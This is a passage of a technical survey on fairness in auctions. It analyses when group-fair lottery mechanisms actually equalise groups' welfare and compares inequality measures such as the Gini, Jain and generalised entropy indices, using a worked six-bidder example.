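In the worked split, group A's expected welfare is 10 × 5/13 = 3.85 and group B's is 4 × 8/13 = 2.46, even though the seller set ε to 0. Jia and colleagues claim ε-group fairness only in the limit as the number of bidders grows, and justify this by the law of large numbers. Under that law, the average of many independent draws from the same distribution converges to the distribution's mean. But a group's welfare under this mechanism depends on its highest bidder, and the highest of many draws need not converge.

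A short calculation shows what the claim requires. Let T_A and T_B be the two groups' highest valuations in the auction half. With ε = 0, the seller sets the chances so that p_A·S_A = p_B·S_B, but the groups' actual expected welfare is p_A·T_A and p_B·T_B. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives

SW_A − SW_B = p_A(T_A − S_A) − p_B(T_B − S_B)

In the worked split, this is (5/13)(10 − 8) − (8/13)(4 − 5) = 1.38. A positive ε adds at most ε to the difference. The mechanism is therefore close to fair when the highest valuation in each group's statistics half is close to the highest in its auction half.

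If valuations have an upper limit h, the highest valuations in the two halves of a group both approach h as the group grows. Suppose each member's valuation is drawn independently from one distribution that reaches up to h. Some share of that distribution lies within, say, 0.1 of h, and by the law of large numbers, about the same share of each half's valuations does too. In a large enough group, both halves therefore contain a bidder whose valuation is within 0.1 of h, and the same holds for any smaller margin. The law of large numbers proves the result when it is applied to the share of bidders near h, not to the average valuation.

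The convergence is quick in the experiment by Jia and colleagues with groups of 100 and 900. The two halves' highest valuations differ by about 0.19 on average in the small group and 0.02 in the large one. The resulting difference in welfare averages less than 0.1, while each group's welfare is about 4.4.

Without an upper limit on valuations, the result depends on how many bidders have very high ones. The next table compares three distributions, all with an average valuation of 5. Under the exponential distribution, the share of people above a given valuation falls by the same factor with each additional unit. Under the Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth, the share falls much more slowly. Here, the share with a valuation above x is (2.5/x)². Each cell gives the average difference between the highest valuations in a group's two halves, with the average highest valuation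 in one half in brackets.

| Valuations | 50 members in each half | 500 in each half | 5,000 in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 10 | 0.19 (9.8) | 0.02 (10.0) | 0.002 (10.0) |
| Exponential | 6.9 (22.5) | 6.9 (34.0) | 6.9 (45.5) |
| Pareto | 26 (31) | 82 (99) | 260 (313) |

On average, the difference between the halves is twice the amount by which the expected highest valuation rises when the number of draws doubles. As the number of draws grows, that rise quickly becomes negligible if valuations are uniformly distributed, stays roughly constant if they are exponentially distributed, and increases if they follow a Pareto distribution.

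Bax (2020), in *Heavy Tails Make Happy Buyers*, found the same pattern in the difference between the highest and second-highest bids, which is the winner's gain in a second-price auction. As the number of bidders grows, the expected gain shrinks under a uniform distribution, stays constant under an exponential distribution and grows under a Pareto distribution.

Mathematicians do have laws of large numbers for the highest of many draws. One of them, which *The Borel-Cantelli Lemmas for contaminated events, and small maxima* (2017) credits to Gnedenko, requires a tail that "varies rapidly", which means, roughly, that people with twice a very high valuation are vanishingly rare compared with people at that valuation. The highest draw divided by a suitable growing number then converges to 1. *A Simple Point Estimator of the Power of Moments* (2017) gives a stricter version by Barndorff-Nielsen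 for distributions without an upper limit. The convergence is certain if, for every δ between 0 and 1, the integral

∫ dF(x)/(1 − F(δx))

is finite, and not otherwise. Here F(x) is the share of people with a valuation of x or less. For an exponential distribution the integral comes to 1/(1 − δ), so the law holds. For a Pareto distribution the integrand falls only in proportion to 1/x, so the integral is infinite and the law fails.

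Even where the law holds, it makes the ratio of the two halves' highest valuations approach 1, while ε-group fairness limits an absolute difference. With exponential valuations, a particular split can leave the groups several units apart, however large they are. But ε-group fairness averages over both the split and the group draw, and a group's best bidder is equally likely to land in either half. The effects of lucky and unlucky splits therefore nearly cancel, and the remaining difference slowly disappears as the groups grow.

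With Pareto valuations they do not cancel out, because a group's chance of being drawn depends on which half its best bidder is in. Suppose one member of group A has a valuation of 10 and everyone else, in both groups, has a valuation of 5. If the high bidder is in the auction half, the top bids in the statistics half are equal, so each group has a 1/2 chance, and expected welfare is 5 for group A and 2.5 for group B. If the high bidder is in the statistics half, group A's chance drops to 1/3, and expected welfare is 1.67 for group A and 3.33 for group B. Averaging the two cases gives group A 3.33 and group B 2.92. Group A keeps an advantage because it is more likely to be drawn when its high bidder is in the auction half and can win.

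Adding more bidders with a valuation of 5 would not change these figures. Outliers remain common under the Pareto distribution in the table, where the highest valuation is more than twice the second-highest in one sale out of four, regardless of the number of bidders. The amounts at stake also grow with the number of bidders, so no fixed ε is large enough for auctions of every size.

No valuation in the example is above 10, so an upper limit on valuations is not enough by itself to secure ε-group fairness, which must hold for every possible list of valuations. The mechanism provides a weaker guarantee that if bidders' valuations are independent draws from a distribution with an upper limit, large groups will very probably have nearly equal welfare.

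Whether an upper limit on valuations is realistic depends on the item. Bugni and Wang (2023), in *Inference in Auctions with Many Bidders Using Transaction Prices*, study Hong Kong's auctions of vehicle number plates, which draw around 100 participants each. Four plates with a single letter and no numbers sold for between 13 and 26 million Hong Kong dollars (about $1.7 million to $3.3 million) from 2019 to 2024. Bugni and Wang compare these prices with those of ordinary plates and suggest that valuations may have no upper limit, although auction theorists commonly assume one. But a single-letter plate is a trophy, and valuations for a modest flat are probably less extreme, because nobody has reason to bid much more than the price of a similar flat nearby.

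A later mechanism by some of the same researchers is better supported. In *Equity by Design in Task Allocation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a reverse auction, where workers bid for tasks and the buyer prefers lower bids. They keep the random split and the group draw but replace the auction inside the group with a lottery, and they equalise the groups' total expected utility instead of welfare. They also prove group fairness only in the limit of many workers.

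In their lottery, a worker's chance of being drawn is inversely proportional to the worker's bid, so the expected cost of a task is the harmonic mean of the bids in the group drawn. No single worker can change this average much in a large group, so the law of large numbers applies directly. In their simulations, the difference between groups in the auction half closely matched the ε that the seller had applied to the other half.

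### Who can expect to benefit

Suppose the seller has made the split and set the group chances but has not yet drawn a group. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two highest valuations among a group's members in the auction half, and let p be the group's chance of being drawn. The member with valuation v₁ has expected utility p(v₁ − v₂), and every other member of the group has expected utility 0.

This follows from the area formula. A bidder in the statistics half cannot win with any bid, and a bidder in the auction half who is not their group's highest there cannot win with any bid below their own valuation. In both cases the area under the curve is zero. With K groups, at most K people have a positive expected utility, and each tie at the top of a group lowers that maximum by one. In the experiment with groups of 100 and 900, at most 2 of the 1,000 people have a positive expected utility.

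The statement is not quite true before the split, because expected benefit averages over all of the rule's random draws, including the split. A bidder who ranks third in their group wins if they land in the auction half, the two bidders above them land in the statistics half, and the seller draws their group.

If the seller assigns each bidder by a separate coin toss and the group's chance is the same for every split, the first two of these conditions both hold with probability 1/8. In general, a bidder ranked r in the group has 2⁻ʳ of the group's chance. The top bidder has half of it, and the ten highest bidders together have 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. These figures follow from the mechanism's rules, but Jia and colleagues do not report them.

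The next table applies it to the group of 100 with valuations spaced evenly between 0 and 10, which wins about 45 percent of the time.

| Rank in the group | Share of the group's chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.022 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.00009 |
| 50 | less than one part in 10¹⁵ | practically 0 |

The split leaves the top bidder no worse off on average. It halves their chance of winning, but it also removes half of the rivals, which doubles the expected gain from winning. The other members gain a little at the seller's expense.

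The split spreads the benefit much further in small groups. In a group of three, the members get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the group's chance, and the remaining 1/8 is the probability that the whole group lands in the statistics half and the item stays unsold. If the seller keeps the chances at 1/3 for group A and 2/3 for group B in the running example, the expected utilities in each group are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, compared with 0.67, 0 and 0 in the simple lottery. The bidder who values the item at 4 now sometimes faces no stronger rival from the same group and could win with an even lower bid. But social welfare falls from 6.67 to 5, and the seller's revenue from 5.33 to 2.

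Treating the group's chance as fixed understates the top bidder's advantage, because the group's chance is higher when the top bidder is in the auction half. In the earlier example, with one valuation of 10 among many of 5, the top bidder has 60 percent of group A's chance rather than 50. The difference is negligible in a large group whose valuations cluster near an upper limit.

A seller could spread the chances more widely by making the statistics set larger. If a fraction s of the bidders go into it, the bidder ranked r has a share of (1 − s)·sʳ⁻¹ of the group's chance. With s = 0.9, the top bidder's share drops to 10 percent and that of the top ten to 65 percent. In the group of 100, the person ranked 50th still has just 0.06 percent, where an equal share would be 1 percent. The expected highest valuation in the auction set falls only from 9.8 to 9.1. A small statistics set, like the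 one in the 2006 auction, concentrates the chances. With s = 0.1, the top bidder alone has 90 percent.

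## Measuring how unequally expected benefit is spread

Under the Group Probability Mechanism, at most two of 1,000 bidders have positive expected utility once the seller makes the split. To tell whether another rule spreads the benefit more evenly, a seller has to measure the spread, and the available measures often disagree.

The next table uses the six bidders to show the disagreements under three rules. The second-price auction is the same as before. The group lottery fixes A's chance at 1/3 and B's at 2/3 before anyone bids, so nobody gains by misreporting. The free lottery, added as a benchmark, gives each bidder a one-in-six chance of winning and charges nothing.

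| Bidder | Auction: expected value | Auction: expected utility | Group lottery: expected value | Group lottery: expected utility | Free lottery: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, valuation 10 | 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| A, valuation 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| A, valuation 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, valuation 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B, valuation 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
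| B, valuation 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

### Gaps, zeros and the worst-off bidder

Jia and colleagues measure individual fairness by the largest gap in expected value within any group. If bidder i has valuation vᵢ and wins with probability xᵢ, the measure is the largest value of

|vᵢxᵢ − vⱼxⱼ|

over all pairs i and j who belong to the same group. It is 10 for the auction, 3.33 for the group lottery and 1.00 for the free lottery.

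This measure depends only on the two people with the widest gap between them. When the seller replaces the auction with the group lottery, the gap in group A falls from 10 to 3.33, because the top bidder loses expected value while the other two still get nothing. The gap in group B rises from 0 to 3.33, but the measure is the larger of the two groups' gaps, so it does not reflect this increase.

A simpler measure is the share of bidders whose expected utility is zero. It is five in six for the auction, four in six for the group lottery and zero for the free lottery. It most closely reflects the complaint that most bidders get nothing, but it ignores amounts, so a one-in-a-billion chance counts as a benefit. For the same reason, almost every bidder in the Group Probability Mechanism counts as benefiting before the split.

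The lowest expected utility corrects for this, since a negligible chance of receiving something gives a negligible expected utility. It is 0 for the auction, 0 for the group lottery and 0.33 for the free lottery. It cannot distinguish the auction from the group lottery, or any two rules that each give somebody an expected utility of 0.

### Similar bidders, similar chances

The best-known definition of individual fairness comes from computer science. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a decision-maker who sorts people into outcomes, such as which credit card offer to show them, and who may do so at random. They require that any two people who are similar for the purpose at hand face similar odds. Someone first has to set a distance d(i, j) between every two people, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. When a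 single item is for sale, the condition becomes

|xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ d(i, j)

Suppose the distance between two bidders is the difference in their valuations divided by 10. A's top two bidders are then 0.2 apart, but their chances of winning the auction differ by 1, so the auction fails. The group lottery fails by more, because B's top two bidders are only 0.1 apart while their chances differ by 2/3. The distances would have to be 5 times as large for the auction to pass and 6.7 times as large for the group lottery to pass.

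Dwork and colleagues also offer a stricter version that uses the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference. Any rule that gives some bidders a chance and others none fails this version, whatever the finite distances between bidders, because the ratio of a positive chance to zero is infinite.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that setting the distances is the hard part. They expect an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to propose or impose the distances, which they want to be public. Distances based on bids, the obvious choice in an auction, would treat a poor household and a rich one with the same need as very different. As a possible correction, Dwork and colleagues suggest treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The top bidders of A and B would then count as alike, but the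 auction gives them chances of 1 and 0 and the group lottery gives them chances of 1/3 and 2/3, so neither treats them alike.

The condition protects individuals but not necessarily groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that it guarantees two groups similar average chances only when the groups are close together under the chosen distance. Groups A and B are not close when distance is based on valuations, so a seller who always sells the item can satisfy the condition and still give group B only a 1/15 chance of winning. The bidders with valuations of 10, 8 and 5 would have chances of 17/30, 11/30 and 2/30, and the other three would have none.

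Dwork and colleagues point out that group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness either, because a group can be treated equally as a whole while parts of it are not. One of their examples is a firm that interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but takes less care to invite the best ones.

*Individual fairness* can also refer to people who are not bidding. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) applies the similarity condition to the web users who see the advertisements. Users whom every advertiser values similarly must have similar chances of seeing each advertisement. Selling each user's attention to the highest bidder generally breaks this condition, since two similar users can see different advertisements because of a tiny difference in bids.

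The free lottery and a seller who never sells both satisfy the similarity condition for every choice of distances, because each gives everyone the same chance. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, object that the condition ignores who deserves what. If every decision of a fair rule were reversed, so that exactly the defendants it would detain were released, the result would count as equally fair. They also object that a rule can only meet the condition or fail it, while a designer often has to choose between two rules that both fail.

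### Comparing every pair of bidders

Finster and colleagues instead rank one rule above another if the difference in utility between any two winners is never larger under the first rule and is sometimes smaller. They focus on utilities after the auction because a winning firm's surplus adds to the capital it can invest or use to survive a bad year. Their main comparison covers only winners, in sales of several items, but they also compare all bidders for cases such as a fishing cooperative whose members have equal claims to a shared resource.

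This ranking requires no choice of index, because any index that adds up an increasing function of the pairwise differences will agree with it. But it often gives no answer. For the six bidders' expected utilities, it cannot rank the auction against the group lottery. The group lottery narrows the difference between A's top bidder and everyone else, but it widens the difference between B's top bidder and the four who get nothing, which was zero in the auction. The free lottery does not outrank the auction either, because it creates differences among the auction's five losers. Only a rule that gave those five exactly equal utilities could outrank the auction.

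To get a number, Finster and colleagues average the squared differences between winners. With k winners, the formula divides by k(k − 1), so it needs at least two winners and cannot apply to the sale of a single item. The version for all n bidders is the usual variance:

(1/(2n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

where uᵢ is bidder i's utility. The result depends heavily on whether the calculation comes before or after the random draw.

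| Rule | Variance of expected utilities | Expected variance after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Group lottery | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Free lottery | 0.24 | 6.25 |

After the draw, the free lottery is by far the most unequal of the three rules, because one person has an item worth 5.5 on average and the other five have nothing.

The variance also satisfies the transfer principle, which economists usually require of an inequality measure. Under this principle, moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must reduce measured inequality. If A's top bidder in the auction gave 0.5 to A's second bidder, the variance would fall from 0.67 to 0.37. Finster and colleagues note that the pairwise ranking does not satisfy the principle. After the same transfer, A's second and third bidders differ by 0.5 where they had been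 equal, so the new distribution does not rank as more equal.

### The Gini and Jain indices

The variance is in squared units of money, so doubling everyone's utility quadruples it. Economists who compare countries or years want a measure that does not depend on the size of the total, and the most familiar is the Gini index. It adds up the differences between all pairs and divides by the average utility ū:

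G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|) / (2n²ū)

An index of 0 means perfect equality. If one person out of n has everything, the index is 1 − 1/n. The index is 0.83 for the auction, 0.67 for the group lottery and 0.27 for the free lottery.

The first two numbers equal the shares of bidders with zero expected benefit, as happens whenever everyone who benefits at all benefits equally. For the group lottery, the Gini index therefore adds no information beyond a count of the bidders with zero expected benefit.

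Engineers who design computer networks use a different index. Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, wanted a number that stays between 0 and 1 and does not depend on how much there is to share. Their index is

J = (Σᵢ uᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ uᵢ²)

Higher scores mean more equality. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) gives the lowest possible score as 1/n. The auction has this minimum score, 1/6, while the group lottery scores 1/3 and the free lottery 0.81. Jain and Chiu suggest reading a score of 0.10 as unfair to 90 percent of users. This reading is exact when everyone who benefits has an equal share, as in the group lottery, where a third of bidders benefit.

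In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) apply Jain's index to bidders' utilities, so payments affect the index. They train neural networks to design airport slot auctions that balance this index against revenue and welfare.

The Gini and Jain indices are undefined if nobody benefits. If A's second bidder also valued the item at 10, the auction price would be 10 and all six utilities would be zero, so both formulas would divide zero by zero.

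Both indices also count each bidder once and do not account for need. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) distinguishes equality, where everyone receives the same amount, from equity, where everyone receives at least what they need. Its example is Australia's child care subsidy. Dividing one quarter's budget equally gives about 1,275 Australian dollars a month per family or 896 per child, and larger families prefer the second division. A housing auction raises the same question, because one bidder may represent a single person and another a family of five.

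### Splitting inequality between and within groups

None of these measures separates inequality between groups from inequality within them. That requires a measure of total inequality that splits into these two parts, which the Gini index does not do cleanly. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) cites the economist Anthony Shorrocks's results that any measure that splits this way and does not depend on the size of the total belongs to the generalised entropy family.

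The generalised entropy index with parameter α is

E_α = (1/(nα(α − 1))) × Σᵢ [(uᵢ/ū)^α − 1]

for any α other than 0 and 1, where it has separate formulas. An index of 0 means perfect equality. With α = 2, the index is half the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It then has a simple relationship to Jain's index, J = 1/(1 + 2E₂), so the two always rank rules in the same order for a given number of bidders.

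The between-group part is the index that would result if every bidder had their own group's average utility. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the index inside each group:

within = Σ_g (n_g/n) × (ū_g/ū)^α × E_α(g)

where n_g is the number of people in group g, ū_g is their average utility and E_α(g) is the index calculated for that group alone. The two parts add up to the total exactly.

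In the second-price auction, the six utilities are 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 1/3. One person has six times the average, so E₂ = (1/12) × (36 − 6) = 2.5, the maximum for six people with non-negative utilities. Group A's average is 2/3 and B's is 0. If every member had their group's average, three people would have twice the overall average and three would have nothing, which gives a between-group part of 0.5. The remaining 2.0 comes from inequality within group A.

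In the group lottery, two people each have an expected benefit of 2/3 and the other four have 0, so E₂ = (1/12) × (9 + 9 − 6) = 1.0. The group averages are equal, so the between-group part is 0 and all of the inequality is within the groups.

| | Auction, α = 2 | Group lottery, α = 2 | Free lottery, α = 2 | Auction, α = 1 | Group lottery, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0 |
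| Within groups | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.79 | 1.10 |

The group lottery halves the measured inequality within groups only because the weights change. One of the three people in group A gets all of the group's benefit under either rule, so A's own index is 1 in both cases. In the auction, A's average is twice the overall average, and squaring that ratio makes A's index count double in the total. With α = 1, which gives the Theil index, each group's weight is its share of the total benefit. The within-group part is then 1.10 under both rules, and the lottery only removes the inequality between the groups.

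A low α makes the index more sensitive to people with very little, and a high α to people with a great deal, so the choice of α can change which rule looks better. Suppose another rule gave one bidder an expected utility of 1 and the other five 1/15 each, the same total as in the group lottery. With α = 2, this rule scores 1.23 and looks worse than the group lottery, which scores 1.0. With α = 1, it scores 0.83 and looks better than the group lottery, which scores 1.10. It also looks better by the Gini index but worse by Jain's index. Which rule is better depends on whether it matters more that five people get a little or that one person gets three quarters of the total.

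Such reversals occur in practice. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies how online recommendation systems divide users' attention among the companies whose products they list. It compares two standard systems and eight methods for making them fairer, using data on video games, game publishers and breweries. The ranking of the methods changed repeatedly as α went from 0 to 2. Some methods had similar total inequality, but most of it was between groups under one method and within groups under another.

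With α = 0 or below, the index is infinite or undefined if anyone has zero utility. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny amount, 10⁻¹² times the average, to everyone's utility. With α = 0, this would give the group lottery a score of about 18, whereas adding 10⁻⁶ times the average would give about 9. Only positive values of α are therefore useful for auctions, where most people have nothing.

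The index also depends on who counts as a bidder. If one of the losers in the group lottery registered under a second name and lost under both, E₂ would rise from 1.0 to 1.25, even though nobody's benefit would change. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* proves that no choice of α fully protects these indices against people with several identities.

### Why equalising groups can increase inequality

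Speicher and colleagues introduced the entropy index to the study of fair algorithms. They asked how removing differences between groups affects individuals. One of their data sets, published by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 5,786 criminal defendants. They trained programs on 70 percent of the cases to predict from five characteristics whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

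They scored each defendant's benefit as 0 if the program labelled the defendant high-risk but they would not have reoffended, 1 if the label was correct, and 2 if the program labelled them low-risk but they did reoffend. They then calculated E₂ and split it by gender and race. For logistic regression, a standard prediction method, the total peaked near 0.6 and the between-group part peaked at 0.01, so nearly all of the inequality was among people of the same gender and race.

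Next, Speicher and colleagues applied a published method for equalising how often white and non-white defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk. They tightened the requirement in twenty steps. As the difference between the groups shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Over part of the range, total inequality rose too.

They also prove that this must happen under certain conditions. Among all programs that reach a required level of accuracy, let T be the one with the least total inequality, with ties going to the smallest between-group part, and let G be one with the least between-group inequality. If G has a smaller between-group part than T, then G must have more total inequality, because otherwise G would have been chosen as T. G's within-group part must then be larger than T's, since its total is higher and its between-group part is smaller.

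The proof uses only the fact that the two parts add up to the total, so it also applies to auctions. Suppose a regulator had to choose between the free lottery and the group lottery. The free lottery has a total inequality of 0.12, of which 0.06 is between the groups. The group lottery has no between-group inequality, but its total is 1.0. A regulator who looked only at the between-group part would choose the group lottery, even though its total inequality is higher.

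Equalising groups can still reduce inequality. The result compares the most equal rule for groups with the most equal rule overall, and a second-price auction is neither. Moving from the auction to the group lottery reduces total inequality from 2.5 to 1.0. The experiment with defendants used only one data set and one way of scoring benefits, and Speicher and colleagues note that other scores are possible.

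The between-group part compares averages, so it can also be positive when the group totals are equal, as with the groups of 100 and 900. If one member of each group has an expected value of 4.4 and the other 998 bidders have zero, the between-group part of E₂ on expected values is 0.89, out of a total of 249.5. Equalizing the two groups' averages would remove at most about 0.4 percent of the total.

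The size of each part also depends on how one draws the groups. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing the population more finely never reduces the between-group part, and in their data its share grew as they combined gender, race and age. If each person is a group of one, the between-group part equals the total inequality. In the group lottery, all of the inequality lies between groups if the two top bidders form one group and the other four form another. A between-group part of zero is therefore informative only together with the within-group part, which *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) lists separately for this reason.

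### Three traps

Jia and colleagues introduce their lottery because most bidders in the Group Probability Mechanism have an expected utility of 0, but they measure the improvement by the gap in expected value, which ignores payment. In the second-price auction, this gap is 10, while the top bidder's advantage after payment is 2. If A's second bidder valued the item at 9.9, that advantage would be 0.1 and the gap would still be 10.

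The gap in expected value is also the same for any two rules that give bidders the same chances of winning, whatever they charge. A seller who paid part of the revenue to the losers would reduce the inequality of expected utility but not this gap. Expected utility is therefore the better quantity to measure for anyone who cares about what bidders gain net of payments.

**Making the best-off worse off also shrinks a gap in utility.** If the seller in the second-price auction set a minimum price of 9.5, the top bidder's utility would fall from 2 to 0.5, and so would the largest gap in utility. Only the seller would be better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that methods for equalising groups often do it, because making the better-off group worse off can be the easiest way to meet the requirement.

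A gap in utility can be misleading, as the group lottery and the free lottery show. All six bidders have a higher expected utility in the free lottery, but the largest gap in utility is 1.33 there and 0.67 in the group lottery, and the variance is twice as high in the free lottery. The group lottery looks more equal by these measures only because the bidders have so little utility to divide, a total of 1.33 instead of 5.5.

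Indices that divide by the average are less vulnerable. The minimum price of 9.5 leaves the Gini, Jain and entropy indices unchanged, and all three rank the free lottery as more equal. But they still improve if the best-off person loses and nobody gains. If the seller took half the benefit that A's top bidder gets in the free lottery, E₂ would fall from 0.12 to 0.07. The lowest expected utility would not improve, which is a good reason to report it next to any index.

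**A gap measured in money shrinks as bidders join.** With one item, the chances of winning add up to at most 1, so an equal lottery gives each person a smaller chance as the number of bidders grows. If the free lottery has 100 copies of each of the six bidders, or 600 people, the largest within-group gap in expected value falls from 1.00 to 0.01, although a bidder with a valuation of 10 still expects two and a half times as much as one with a valuation of 4. The Gini index remains 0.27 and E₂ remains 0.12, since copying the whole population does not affect them.

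The similarity condition has the same weakness when it limits the difference between two bidders' chances of winning. If no one's chance exceeds 0.01, no two chances can differ by more than 0.01, so the condition restricts only pairs of bidders who are less than 0.01 apart. The version that limits the ratio of the chances does not have this problem.

A small gap is hard to interpret without the average expected value. Jia and colleagues report a gap of 0.2 for their lottery with 1,000 bidders whose valuations are all below 10, and describe it as almost perfect individual fairness. But the bidders' expected values add up to less than 10, so their average is below 0.01 and the gap is more than twenty times that.

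## Score-weighted lotteries

Under the group lottery and the Group Probability Mechanism, only the strongest bidder in each group can win, so most people have no chance. Jia and colleagues propose a second rule, the Group Score Mechanism, under which anyone in the auction half can win. It is a score-weighted lottery, in which each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to a score that the seller computes from the bid. Each group has its own score function, so the seller can favour one group over another. Lower bids still get a score, so by the area formula a bidder who wins can expect to gain.

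### How the Group Score Mechanism works

1. The seller collects all the bids and splits the bidders at random into a statistics half and an auction half, as in the Group Probability Mechanism.
2. Using the statistics half, the seller learns one score function per group. The function turns a bid into a score that is never negative and never falls as the bid rises.
3. The seller scores every bidder in the auction half. A bidder's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of all the scores in that half, whatever the group.
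4. The seller draws a winner with those chances and charges the winner the price that Myerson's formula requires.

There is no separate group draw. A group's chance of winning is the sum of its members' chances.

Suppose all six bidders of the running example are in the auction half, and the seller has already chosen a score equal to the bid in group A and four times the bid in group B. The scores are 10, 8 and 4 in A and 20, 16 and 8 in B, for a total of 66.

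| Bidder | Chance of winning | Expected value | Price if they win | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, valuation 10 | 10/66 | 1.52 | 4.73 | 0.80 |
| A, valuation 8 | 8/66 | 0.97 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| A, valuation 4 | 4/66 | 0.24 | 1.96 | 0.12 |
| B, valuation 5 | 20/66 | 1.52 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| B, valuation 4 | 16/66 | 0.97 | 1.82 | 0.53 |
| B, valuation 2 | 8/66 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Each group has an expected welfare of 2.73, and nobody has an expected utility of zero. The factor of 4 makes the groups' expected welfare equal because a group's expected welfare is proportional to the sum of each member's score times that member's valuation. With scores equal to bids, that sum is 100 + 64 + 16 = 180 in group A and 25 + 16 + 4 = 45 in group B.

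The expected utilities come from the area formula. Let c be the group's factor, so that a bid of z earns a score of cz, and let R be the sum of everyone else's scores. The chance of winning with a bid of z is cz/(cz + R), and the area under that curve up to the valuation v is

U(v) = v − (R/c) × ln(1 + cv/R)

For A's top bidder, c is 1 and R is 56, so U = 10 − 56 × ln(66/56) = 0.80. Dividing U by the chance of winning gives a gain of 5.27 per win, so the price is 10 − 5.27 = 4.73.

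All six prices are a little under half the winner's valuation. When a bidder's score is small compared with the total, doubling the bid nearly doubles the chance of winning. The chance curve is therefore almost a straight line through zero, and the area under it is about half of the rectangle around it. A bidder with a chance x keeps about 1/2 + x/6 of their expected value. B's members have larger chances than A's, so they keep slightly more. The two groups therefore have equal welfare but slightly different total expected utilities, 1.43 for A and 1.50 for B.

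With many bidders, every bidder's chance of winning is small and the difference disappears. This is an advantage over the group lottery, which gave the groups of 100 and 900 equal welfare but very unequal utility. With scores proportional to bids, the groups have equal welfare and each keeps about half of it as utility.

The score-weighted lottery also spreads benefit more evenly than the group lottery, by the measures of the previous section. For expected utility, E₂ is 0.17, compared with 1.0 for the group lottery and 0.12 for the free lottery, and almost none of this inequality is between the groups. The Gini index is 0.32, compared with 0.67 for the group lottery. The bidder with a valuation of 2 still does better in the free lottery, with an expected utility of 0.33, because winners pay nothing.

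Making the groups equal leads to unequal treatment of similar bidders in different groups. The bidder in B who values the item at 4 has a 24 percent chance of winning, while the bidder in A with the same valuation has a 6 percent chance. With the distance used earlier, the difference in valuations divided by 10, the lottery satisfies the similarity condition within each group. It fails the condition across groups, because these two bidders are at distance zero but have different chances of winning.

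### How the seller learns the scores

A single factor per group was enough in the example, but Jia and colleagues use small neural networks to determine the whole shape of each score function. The design comes from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on teams of cooperating software agents. In that paper, a network combines the agents' individual estimates of how well they are doing into one team estimate, which must never fall when an individual estimate rises. Similarly, a score in an auction must never fall when the bid rises.

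A score function of this type has the form

s(b) = w₁·h(a₁b + t₁) + w₂·h(a₂b + t₂) + …

where h is a fixed rising function and the weights w and a are never negative. Raising b can then only raise each term or leave it unchanged. The constants t may have either sign. Take h to be a ramp, which equals its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. One term with w = 4, a = 1 and t = 0 gives group B's score in the example. Adding a second term with t = −6 would make the score climb faster for bids above 6.

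A second set of small networks, called hypernetworks, produces the weights. In the original design, each has two layers and takes an absolute value at the end, so the weights cannot be negative. The hypernetworks take the general state of the game as input. The main network does not receive this information directly because it may raise or lower the result. In an auction, for instance, a group whose members bid high should get a lower factor, but a higher bid must never lower that bidder's own score.

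*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation* states that such a network can approximate any monotonic function if it is wide enough. For a single input, this is true if h is S-shaped. If h is a ramp, the slope of the sum cannot decrease as the bid rises, so the sum cannot reproduce a score such as the square root of the bid, which would narrow the differences among a group's members.

Jia and colleagues train the networks by dual ascent, a method for optimising under constraints. Suppose the seller wants to maximise social welfare while keeping the groups' expected welfare within ε of each other. The method replaces this limit with a penalty, equal to a multiplier times the amount by which the difference exceeds ε. It then alternates between adjusting the scores to maximise social welfare minus the penalty and updating the multiplier. The multiplier goes up if the difference is still above ε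 and down if it is below, though never to less than zero. Tibshirani, in *Dual Ascent*, compares the multipliers to prices for shared resources, which rise when a resource is overused.

In the running example, if group A's score is the bid and group B's is m times the bid, m is the only number to learn. At m = 1, group A's welfare is 5.45 and group B's is 1.36, a difference of 4.09, and social welfare is 6.82. At m = 4, the difference is zero and social welfare is 5.45. Each unit of difference removed therefore lowers social welfare by a third of a unit. While the penalty per unit of difference is below 1/3, the difference widens during training. The penalty keeps rising until it passes 1/3, and then raising m improves the training objective. If m goes above 4, group B's welfare exceeds group A's, and a second penalty, on differences in that direction, starts to rise.

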